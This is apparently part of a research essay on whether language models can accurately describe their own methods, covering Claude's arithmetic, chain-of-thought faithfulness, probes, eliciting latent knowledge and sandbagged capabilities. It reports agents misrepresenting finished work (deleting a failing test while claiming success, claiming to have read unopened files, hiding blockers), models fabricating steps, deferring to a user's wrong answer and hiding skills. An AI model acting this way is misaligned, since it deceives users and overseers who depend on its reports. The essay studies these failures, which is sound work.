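Intellectualists still have to show that Claude knows its method is a way to add. The features in the graph represent things like numbers ending in 6 and sums near 92. None seems to represent the fact that a sum's rough size and last digit together determine it. Since the tools miss so much, this is only weak evidence that Claude doesn't represent this fact.

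There is better evidence that Claude represents what kind of task it is doing. Given the expression (4 + 5) * 3, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying 9, but other features, which respond to the type of expression, lead it to use 9 as an intermediate step. This supports the claim that Claude adds intentionally, which know-how may require. But a person can recognise that a problem calls for addition without knowing anything about how she adds.

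Beckmann and Queloz would credit a network like Nanda's with some understanding of its own. But Nanda and colleagues also understand why the method works. The total score is highest at the right answer because the cosines all equal 1 there, and the network can add correctly without representing that fact.

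## Written reasoning and work reports as records of method

When a model works out 36 + 59 in writing before it answers, "carry the 1" can be a step in the addition as well as a description of one. A model that writes "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" and then adds the 1 to the tens has stated a fact about the sum and acted on it, which makes the intellectualist's case easier to argue. What the model says about carrying is true, though it still gets from each line to the next by steps it doesn't write down, as with any written rule.

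However, a model could write the same sentences after reaching 95 by another method. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it reviewed treat a chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. It argues that nobody should do so without checking the text against what happens inside the model.

### A square root and two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues checked three pieces of Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning in this way. In one, Claude found the square root of 0.64 by first finding the square root of 64, as it had written.

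In another, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the trace contains no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without caring whether it is true. They admit their tools could have missed something. For example, Claude might have favoured guesses close to 1 or −1, where the cosines of large random numbers most often fall.

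The last problem used the same cosine and then multiplied it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards from that answer. It divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplied 0.8 by 5 and agreed with the user. (The cosine is about 0.76 if the number is in radians.) When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8.

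They also varied the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's working consistently ended at the number the user had given. In the square root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

These are only three examples, and Lindsey and colleagues already had a good idea of what they would find. The trace also doesn't explain why Claude paid attention to the user's answer. But the backwards working shows that whether an answer depends on the written reasoning is a separate question from whether the steps came from where the text implies they did. Once Claude had written 0.8, later passes could read it and multiply it by 5, so the final 4 may well have depended on the text. The working was still misleading, because 0.8 came from the user's answer and not from a cosine.

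### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can also test models without looking inside them by changing a suggestion and observing the answer. In one of the tests Miles Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). Models became more likely to choose (A) for the next question, and their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

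The models in that study hadn't been trained to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models that had, using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that mentioned it was often below 20 percent. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding models for correct answers made them mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews other work that found reasoning models to be more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

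Eftekharizadeh's models also left out the expert who had influenced their answers, but they wrote their explanations after answering. Chen's models wrote their reasoning first and still left out the hint, so asking for the reasoning before the answer doesn't ensure that it includes what influenced the answer.

Leaving out a hint differs from inventing a step. Suppose a model compares four options honestly, finds two of them about equally good, and picks the one the professor favours without saying so. Its written reasoning is true but incomplete, like that of a shopper who says she chose the stockings that seemed best. If the model instead writes reasoning to support whichever option the professor favours, the case is more like Claude's cosine calculation. The rate at which models mention hints doesn't distinguish these cases.

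We should most expect written reasoning to be unfaithful when the prompt contains a hint, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A low faithfulness score on prompts with hints is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning a model writes during a long calculation.

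### Whether the answer needs the text

In 2023, to test whether models need their written reasoning, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut it short or removed steps and checked whether the answer changed. Larger models seemed to rely on it less. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead puts mistakes into the reasoning and checks whether the rest of the text follows them. It concludes that a task's difficulty affects how much the reasoning matters.

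*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which models' answers depended more on their written reasoning when problems needed more computation and when the models had been trained specifically to reason. Larger models that lacked this training tended not to rely on what they had written, so size may not be the important factor.

Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and called this "performative" reasoning. A reader can't easily tell which parts are performative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* compares how important individual steps look with how much they matter, and its title suggests that a step's appearance may be a poor guide to its importance.

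### Carrying the 1 in Olmo 3

Addition is good for studying this because the researcher knows exactly what each step should be. Dalton chose Olmo 3 because its developers have published versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the accuracy of the three versions on sums of two, four and six digits.

| Version | What the latest stage of training added | Answer only | With written working |
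|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitating example responses | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| DPO | Preferring the better of two responses | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | Rewards for answers that a program can check | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final version's improvement was statistically significant, and it wasn't significantly larger than the SFT version's. Each row also excludes sums that version didn't finish. The final version sometimes kept writing without reaching an answer, especially with six digits, so the table overstates its performance.

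Dalton trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to detect carries from the activity inside the SFT and final versions. Just before the model began to write, the probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71 percent accuracy in the SFT version and 74 percent in the final one. Always guessing the more common case would have been 57 percent accurate. Two thirds of the way through the working, the probes' accuracy was only 57 and 61 percent. The carries were therefore detectable, but much less clearly than in Yan's study of Llama, and hardly at all partway through the working. Perhaps a model has less need to keep track of a carry internally once it has written the carry down.

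**Changing the carries.** If Olmo's internal activity contains a carry that it uses, changing this carry should change the answer in a predictable way. In 36 + 59, for example, removing the carry into the tens should give 85 instead of 95, with the 5 unchanged. Dalton tried three ways of doing this:

- Pushing the activity in the direction that the probes had picked out had no more effect than pushing it in random directions.
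- Training a tool to find the part of the activity that holds the carry, then swapping that part between two sums, gave exactly the predicted answer in 1 of 64 tests for the SFT version and 8 of 64 for the final one. The part it found was about half of all the activity at that point, so it wasn't very selective either.
- Copying all the activity from the eight tokens before the relevant column, at one late layer, never gave the predicted answer in 64 tests.

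Nobody has found a carry inside Olmo that behaves as the school method requires. Olmo might add without carries, but these failures don't show that, because a carry could be spread over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed.

The written carries were easier to test. In one experiment, Dalton gave the SFT and final versions each other's working on 100 sums of two or four digits, cut off just before the final answer. The SFT version got 89 percent right with its own working and 96 percent with the final version's. The final version got 95 percent right with its own working and 91 percent with the SFT version's.

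But with no working, the two versions got 99 and 98 percent of these sums right, so writing it out made them slightly less accurate. On ten sums that both versions could do directly, the SFT version had written working that led to a wrong answer. When Dalton supplied this working, the SFT version gave the wrong answer all ten times. The final version gave the wrong answer seven times and the right answer three times.

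This is strong evidence that the text affects the answer, since the text could override a sum the model was able to do. It is weaker evidence that the model adds by the method in the text, because most of the answer's digits are usually on the page by the end of the working, and a model could copy them. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the working, checked it or extracted an answer from it.

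Accuracy was much lower with unfinished working than with none. It fell to between 17 and 22 percent when Dalton stopped the working two thirds of the way through and asked for the answer. The partial results already in the text may have drawn the models towards wrong numbers, though the models could probably still add. In a related test, few answers became reliably correct before the last part of the working. This counts against the idea that Olmo computes the sum at the start and that the written working has no effect on the answer, although a probe might still find the answer early.

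**Blocking the carries.** Dalton also prevented the models from attending to particular statements in their working, and scored each statement by how much this changed the rest:

*importance = the larger of (greatest average change in any later statement) and (average change in the answer)*

Here "change" means the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Statements that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", scored higher in the DPO and final versions than in the SFT version. Statements that only repeated the question scored low in all three.

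Those scores came from keeping the rest of the text fixed. When the models could write their own continuation, blocking a statement that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random one. Dalton suspected that the models were recovering the carry from the previous statement, which might say that the tens add up to 12, so write 2 and carry 1. Blocking both statements had a much larger effect on how many sums the models got right:

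| Version | Nothing blocked | Two random statements blocked | Both carry statements blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

Dalton reports 51 sums, but these percentages fit a sample of 28. On Dalton's main measure, whether the digit in the relevant column changed, the effect was clear only for the final version. Blocking both statements also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not account for all of the damage.

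The result is a problem for any test that removes one step at a time. The statement that used a carry looked unnecessary when Dalton blocked it alone, possibly because the model could still read the carry in the statement before it. A researcher who stopped after the first test might have called the carrying performative.

A model can also depend on the text without using it well. The DPO version was about as sensitive to its carry statements as the final version, but writing out the working didn't improve that version's accuracy. For subtraction, the three versions differed less in how much they relied on statements about borrowing.

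Dalton studied one small model family and doesn't claim to have settled whether its reasoning is faithful. Still, Olmo seems to have two ways of adding. It can do many sums directly, by a method nobody has identified, and it can also write them out in columns, where what it writes about carrying affects what it writes next. "I carried the 1" would be roughly true of the column method and, as far as anyone knows, not of the direct one. If a model gives this account of every sum, whether it is right depends on which method it used.

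### Reports of finished work

Much of what people now read from models is an agent's report on a job, such as fixing a program or reviewing a set of documents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a coding agent asked to update some tests. The agent couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted it. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its report it told the user that the tests had been converted, and added a green tick.

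This is almost the opposite of Claude's account of carrying the 1. The agent's written reasoning was accurate, so the agent had the information but left it out of its report. About 2 percent of the 8,600 real coding sessions that Zhang examined contained a severe misrepresentation of success.

Less severe cases may be much more common, at least in tests that invite them. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their reports with the records of what they had opened. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. The agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as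 those that had opened every file.

The newest models still have this problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In two tests of what OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception", the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models otherwise did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in ordinary use.

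### What was done and how it was done

It would be a mistake to add these findings to the evidence that models can't describe their own methods. An agent that says it read every file has misreported what it did. Claude correctly reports what it did, which was to add 36 and 59, and misdescribes how. The two kinds of error call for different checks:

| Claim | What it is about | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
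| "I read all the files" | What the agent did | Look at the record of files it opened |
| "I used a calculator" | What the model did | See whether it had a calculator and called it |
| "I chose B on the evidence" | How the model chose | Remove the hint and see whether the answer changes |
| "I carried the 1", of a sum done in one pass | How the model added | Trace the computation inside the network |

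When an agent opens a file, the transcript records it, and the agent can normally read that record when it writes its report, although the early part of a very long session may no longer be available. The transcript doesn't record the computation inside a forward pass. The hint is an intermediate case, because the model can read it but the text doesn't record what effect it had.

So when an agent gives a false report of what it did, the cause is usually less a lack of self-knowledge than what the agent puts in its reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives some support for this, reporting that instructions added to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The instructions couldn't have specified which file was missing, so the model must already have been able to find that out. The same approach is unlikely to work for addition. Telling Claude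 3.5 Haiku to be honest about how it added 36 and 59 would help only if the forward passes that write the explanation can use information about the method, and nobody has shown that they can.

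## Getting facts, skills and methods out of models

Instructions to report obstacles worked on OpenAI's models because a missing file is a fact they could find out. The same instructions wouldn't make a model better at finding files, or tell anyone how it searches. Elicitation can aim at a fact, a skill or a method, and each has its own test of success:

| Target | Example of a request | Test of success |
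|---|---|---|
| Fact | "What is 36 plus 59?" | The answer is true |
| Skill | A thousand new sums | The model reliably gets them right |
| Method | "How did you add 36 and 59?" | The account matches the procedure the model used |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the right answer to 36 plus 59 but fails the test for a method.

### Facts that only the model can see

A fact is easy to elicit if people can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked what to do when they can't. They imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond and which an AI operates as follows:

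1. A network called the predictor receives camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan.
2. The AI estimates how people would judge each predicted video.
3. It carries out the plan whose video people would like best.

Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. People would approve of this plan. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so it seems to "know" that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to report that.

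The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an added part that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions, on cases that people can judge with confidence. However, two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" answers according to what the predictor has inferred, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If people also make mistakes in the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

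Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, even when all the feedback during training is correct. Despite the paper's title, the theorem leaves open methods that look inside the network, and it doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest agent, or even that this is likely.

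### Whether the predictor holds propositions

Christiano and colleagues credit the predictor with knowledge because it couldn't otherwise have predicted the video. They are inferring knowledge-that from skill, and Ryle would have been suspicious of that inference. Perhaps the predictor is only skilled at predicting videos and has no such knowledge.

The problem doesn't require the predictor to hold propositions in any strict sense, though. Christiano and colleagues give informal signs of knowledge but no formal definition. One sign is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and the predictor does better because of this. Knowledge in this sense is close to tacit knowledge. In one of their examples, the predictor represents what is at each point in space but doesn't separately represent that the diamond is in a robber's bag. An honest reporter would search the points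 for the diamond and then put the result into words.

This works only if there is a correct way to put the result into words. Suppose people think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while the model attributes it to viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, it's unclear whether "there was miasma" would be an honest answer from the model. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and focus on questions with a clear meaning.

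Friedl and colleagues need a stronger assumption. In their formal version, the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, such as whether the sun is shining, and the agent assigns probabilities to their values:

*honest answer = the value y that maximises P(Y = y | what the agent observes), according to the agent's own beliefs*

An agent that assigns a probability to "the sun is shining" has something very like a propositional attitude. So the formal version presupposes roughly what intellectualists want, while the informal version needs only a state that tracks the fact and a way to translate that state.

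Both versions concern facts about the world, such as where the diamond is. A perfect solution would reveal the theft but not how the predictor arrived at its prediction.

### What a probe can read

Researchers sometimes try to bypass the reporter and use a probe to read the fact from the model's internal activity. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structured but Silent* for three questions about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything, as booking a flight would. They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the activity of Llama 3.1 8B just before it began to reply. They also showed the model four examples and asked it to label requests itself. The results on 920 new requests were as follows.

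| Question | Probe correct | Model's own answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3% | 78.8% |
| Needs processing | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Changes something | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| All three | 94.0% | 68.0% |

Much of the information about the labels is in the wording of the requests, so the probe's 94 percent score doesn't establish that Llama knows the labels and can't say them. Classifiers that saw only the text got all three labels right 83 to 86 percent of the time. Choo and colleagues also wrote requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number of cables in stock. On these, the probe's score fell to 60 percent, and the text classifiers' scores fell to between 36 and 39 percent. Llama's activity therefore contains some information beyond what those classifiers found in the wording, but less than the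 probe's 94 percent suggests.

The probe also had 1,600 examples from which to learn what the researchers meant by each label, whereas Llama had only their definitions and four examples. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or further training might get Llama to produce the labels.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model knows what the probe reads. A doctor can measure a patient's blood sugar without the patient knowing what it is. Choo and colleagues didn't test whether Llama uses the information. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this for a probe that reads whether Gemma-2-9B will answer "true" or "false". When they removed features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output, up to 27 percent of the answers flipped. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random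 ones flipped 1 percent. The contrast was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other (12.2 percent against 8.5). Still, much of what a probe relies on may have little to do with what the model does.

Latent knowledge can also be defined by behaviour. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a biomedical term's identifier if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. A model is unlikely to guess a long identifier by luck, so one correct answer suggests that it has stored something. But a person who gave 49 wrong identifiers and one right one wouldn't know the identifier, because she couldn't tell which of her answers was right.

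### Skills that ordinary prompts miss

If a model answers that it can't do a task, or describes the task badly, this is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Answering uses a different computation from doing the task, and the answer may reflect what people have written about older models. H.M., who had amnesia, got better at mirror drawing without remembering that he had ever done it, so an interviewer who only asked him about it would have missed the improvement.

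A model's prediction that it can do a task isn't reliable either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do, but newer and larger models generally weren't better at this than older and smaller ones, except among Claude models.

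Training can improve these estimates, but it can also damage the skill being estimated. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it or pass it to a stronger system. When they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the correct decisions on mathematics questions, its performance on the mathematics fell to 13 percent of its previous level. Rewarding correct decisions instead raised the model's self-assessment score from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, without harming its mathematics.

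The better test is to give the model the task, but one failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model said yes to all of them, so it scored 50 percent and seemed to have no skill.

The model answers yes when its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". Suppose the difference is usually about 6 for valid conclusions and about 4 for invalid ones. The model will always answer yes, even though its scores differ between the two kinds. A tester who counts only differences above 5 as a yes will get mostly correct answers. Villuri and colleagues made a similar correction by changing a single number, and accuracy rose to 81 percent. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly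 the same effect, raising accuracy to 82 percent, mainly because the examples moved the differences close to zero, where the answer changes.

Their method can also suggest that a skill really is missing. When the task was to follow an ant's moves around a grid, and the paths were long, neither the model's scores nor a probe could distinguish true final positions from false ones much better than chance. There was apparently nothing for a better prompt to bring out. (The format of the answer can mislead testers too. An 8-billion-parameter model did worse than a smaller one partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".)

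Researchers have trained some models to hide a skill. A "password-locked" model does a task well only if the prompt contains a certain string. The usual remedy is fine-tuning (further training) on examples of the task. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a small number of correct demonstrations can recover the hidden skill.

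Fine-tuning changes the weights, however, so it might teach the model a skill it never had. This is unlikely if a few demonstrations restore good performance on many cases they don't cover, but there is no sharp line between teaching a skill and eliciting one. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) has better evidence that the skill was already there. It altered the internal activity of eleven locked models without changing their weights, and this worked as well as fine-tuning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with random rewards, which is clever because random rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

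These successes may not carry over to models that hide skills for their own reasons. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such models. A tester who has tried several prompts and some fine-tuning without eliciting a skill has good evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself and can't explain its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from it that people could learn. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, can be passed on to someone else and contains nothing irrelevant.

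They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to plans found by its search. They kept a pattern only if it contained information that was missing from human games and if another AI could learn from it. Then they chose chess positions that illustrated each concept. Four grandmasters went through three phases:

1. They chose moves in a set of positions.
2. They saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations.
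3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

In one position, AlphaZero's line was to attack with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's defences, and then retreat the bishop to a better square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop to that square straight away, but understood the reason for AlphaZero's move when shown it.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it after |
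|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by only one position. The study also had no comparison group, so the players may have improved because the new positions were easier or because they had learned to expect strange moves.

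If the improvement was real, the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero that nobody had put into words. They learned it from examples, much as the Glasgow physicists learned from their Russian colleague how to measure sapphire. But the study tested their skill, by checking whether they chose AlphaZero's moves. They could have chosen the same moves for different reasons, and they don't search through positions as AlphaZero does.

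When Schut and colleagues strengthened AlphaZero's internal patterns for strategic themes that people already know, it solved more puzzles on those themes, so such patterns can affect its play. Their concepts are therefore better supported as a description of AlphaZero's method than Claude's explanation about carrying is as a description of Claude's. Even so, a list of concepts only partly explains how AlphaZero chooses a move.

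### A proof without an account of its discovery

People often don't need the method because they can check the result. For example, someone used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the map. To check a counterexample, a computer only has to confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it.

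The calculation proves that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't show how the model found the counterexample. It would be the same whether the model had an insight or tried millions of candidates. Mathematicians could rely on the result even if the model's account of its search were completely false.

In the SmartVault, no program can check whether the diamond is still there when the camera shows a false image, so people have to rely on the reporter or find out how the predictor reached its answer. Knowing a model's method matters more when its results are harder to check.

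### Lies, honest errors and indifference to truth

When Claude says "I carried the 1" but didn't, whether it is being dishonest depends on what it believes about its method, if it has any such belief.

| Reading | What Claude believes about its method | What training could target |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | That it didn't carry the 1 | Saying what it believes |
| Honest error | That it carried the 1 | Learning what its method is |
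| Assertion without regard to truth | Possibly nothing | Admitting that it doesn't know |

To show that Claude is lying, we would need evidence that it represents its real method and says something else. Nobody has found such evidence, and none of the traced features seems to represent that Claude is using two paths. Roughly this kind of evidence exists for another subject. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that a model's internal activity separately encodes whether a math problem is solvable and whether the model will say it is. A model that represented a problem as unsolvable, used this information and still called the problem solvable would more plausibly be lying.

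The coding agent that deleted a failing test is also a better candidate, because it had noted the deletion in its reasoning before it misled the user.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest error with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When they wrongly tell him that a player is offside, he rules the player offside. He is honest because he says what he believes, but he isn't truthful. On this reading, Claude sincerely believes that it carried the 1. For that to be true, Claude would have to do more than write the sentence. It would also have to rely on the claim elsewhere, for instance when predicting which sums it will get wrong, and give it up when shown good evidence against it.

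The remaining reading is Frankfurt's "bullshit", the term Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude's invented cosine. It fits Anthropic's guess that Claude learned to produce the explanations people usually write. It also requires the fewest assumptions about what Claude believes. However, Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could care about the truth, which may not be true of Claude.

Some evidence suggests that models' statements about themselves are generic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only 0.24 with what they did. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. So the models seemed to have no special information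 about themselves. This counts against lying, since to lie they would need to know how they would really behave. They could still be either mistaken or indifferent to the truth, because a generic belief about oneself can be sincere but wrong, as when a man assumes he snores because most men his age do.

Indifference seems the most likely explanation for Claude's account of carrying, and lying the least likely. But the evidence is thin, and the same model may lie about one thing and be honestly wrong about another. Eftekharizadeh's models rarely mentioned the expert who had swayed them, and their transcripts are compatible with indifference, lying or honest error.

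Honesty training, which is meant to make a model say what it believes, could help with the coding agent but can't correct an honest error about carrying. Even a perfectly honest Claude would go on saying that it carried the 1. Friedl and colleagues show that honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent, but only if the agent has enough information to work out the truth. Nobody has shown that Claude has this information when it writes its explanation. Training a model on facts that researchers have found inside it, as Li and colleagues did, addresses the error more directly.

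Ordinary human feedback could make the problem worse. Most people who read "I carried the 1" would accept it, because that is how they add. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will eventually give the answers the evaluator believes. Real models aren't the ideal agents of the theorem, but they have the same incentive. A rater who rewards plausible explanations will teach a model to say it carried the 1, whether or not it did.

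If Claude is merely indifferent to how it added, training could reward it for admitting ignorance. Developers would also have to reward correct self-descriptions, or Claude could score well by always saying that it doesn't know. For now, a good answer might be that 36 plus 59 can be worked out by carrying the 1, but that Claude can't tell whether it used that method. The user would still get a correct lesson in addition, without a false claim about Claude.
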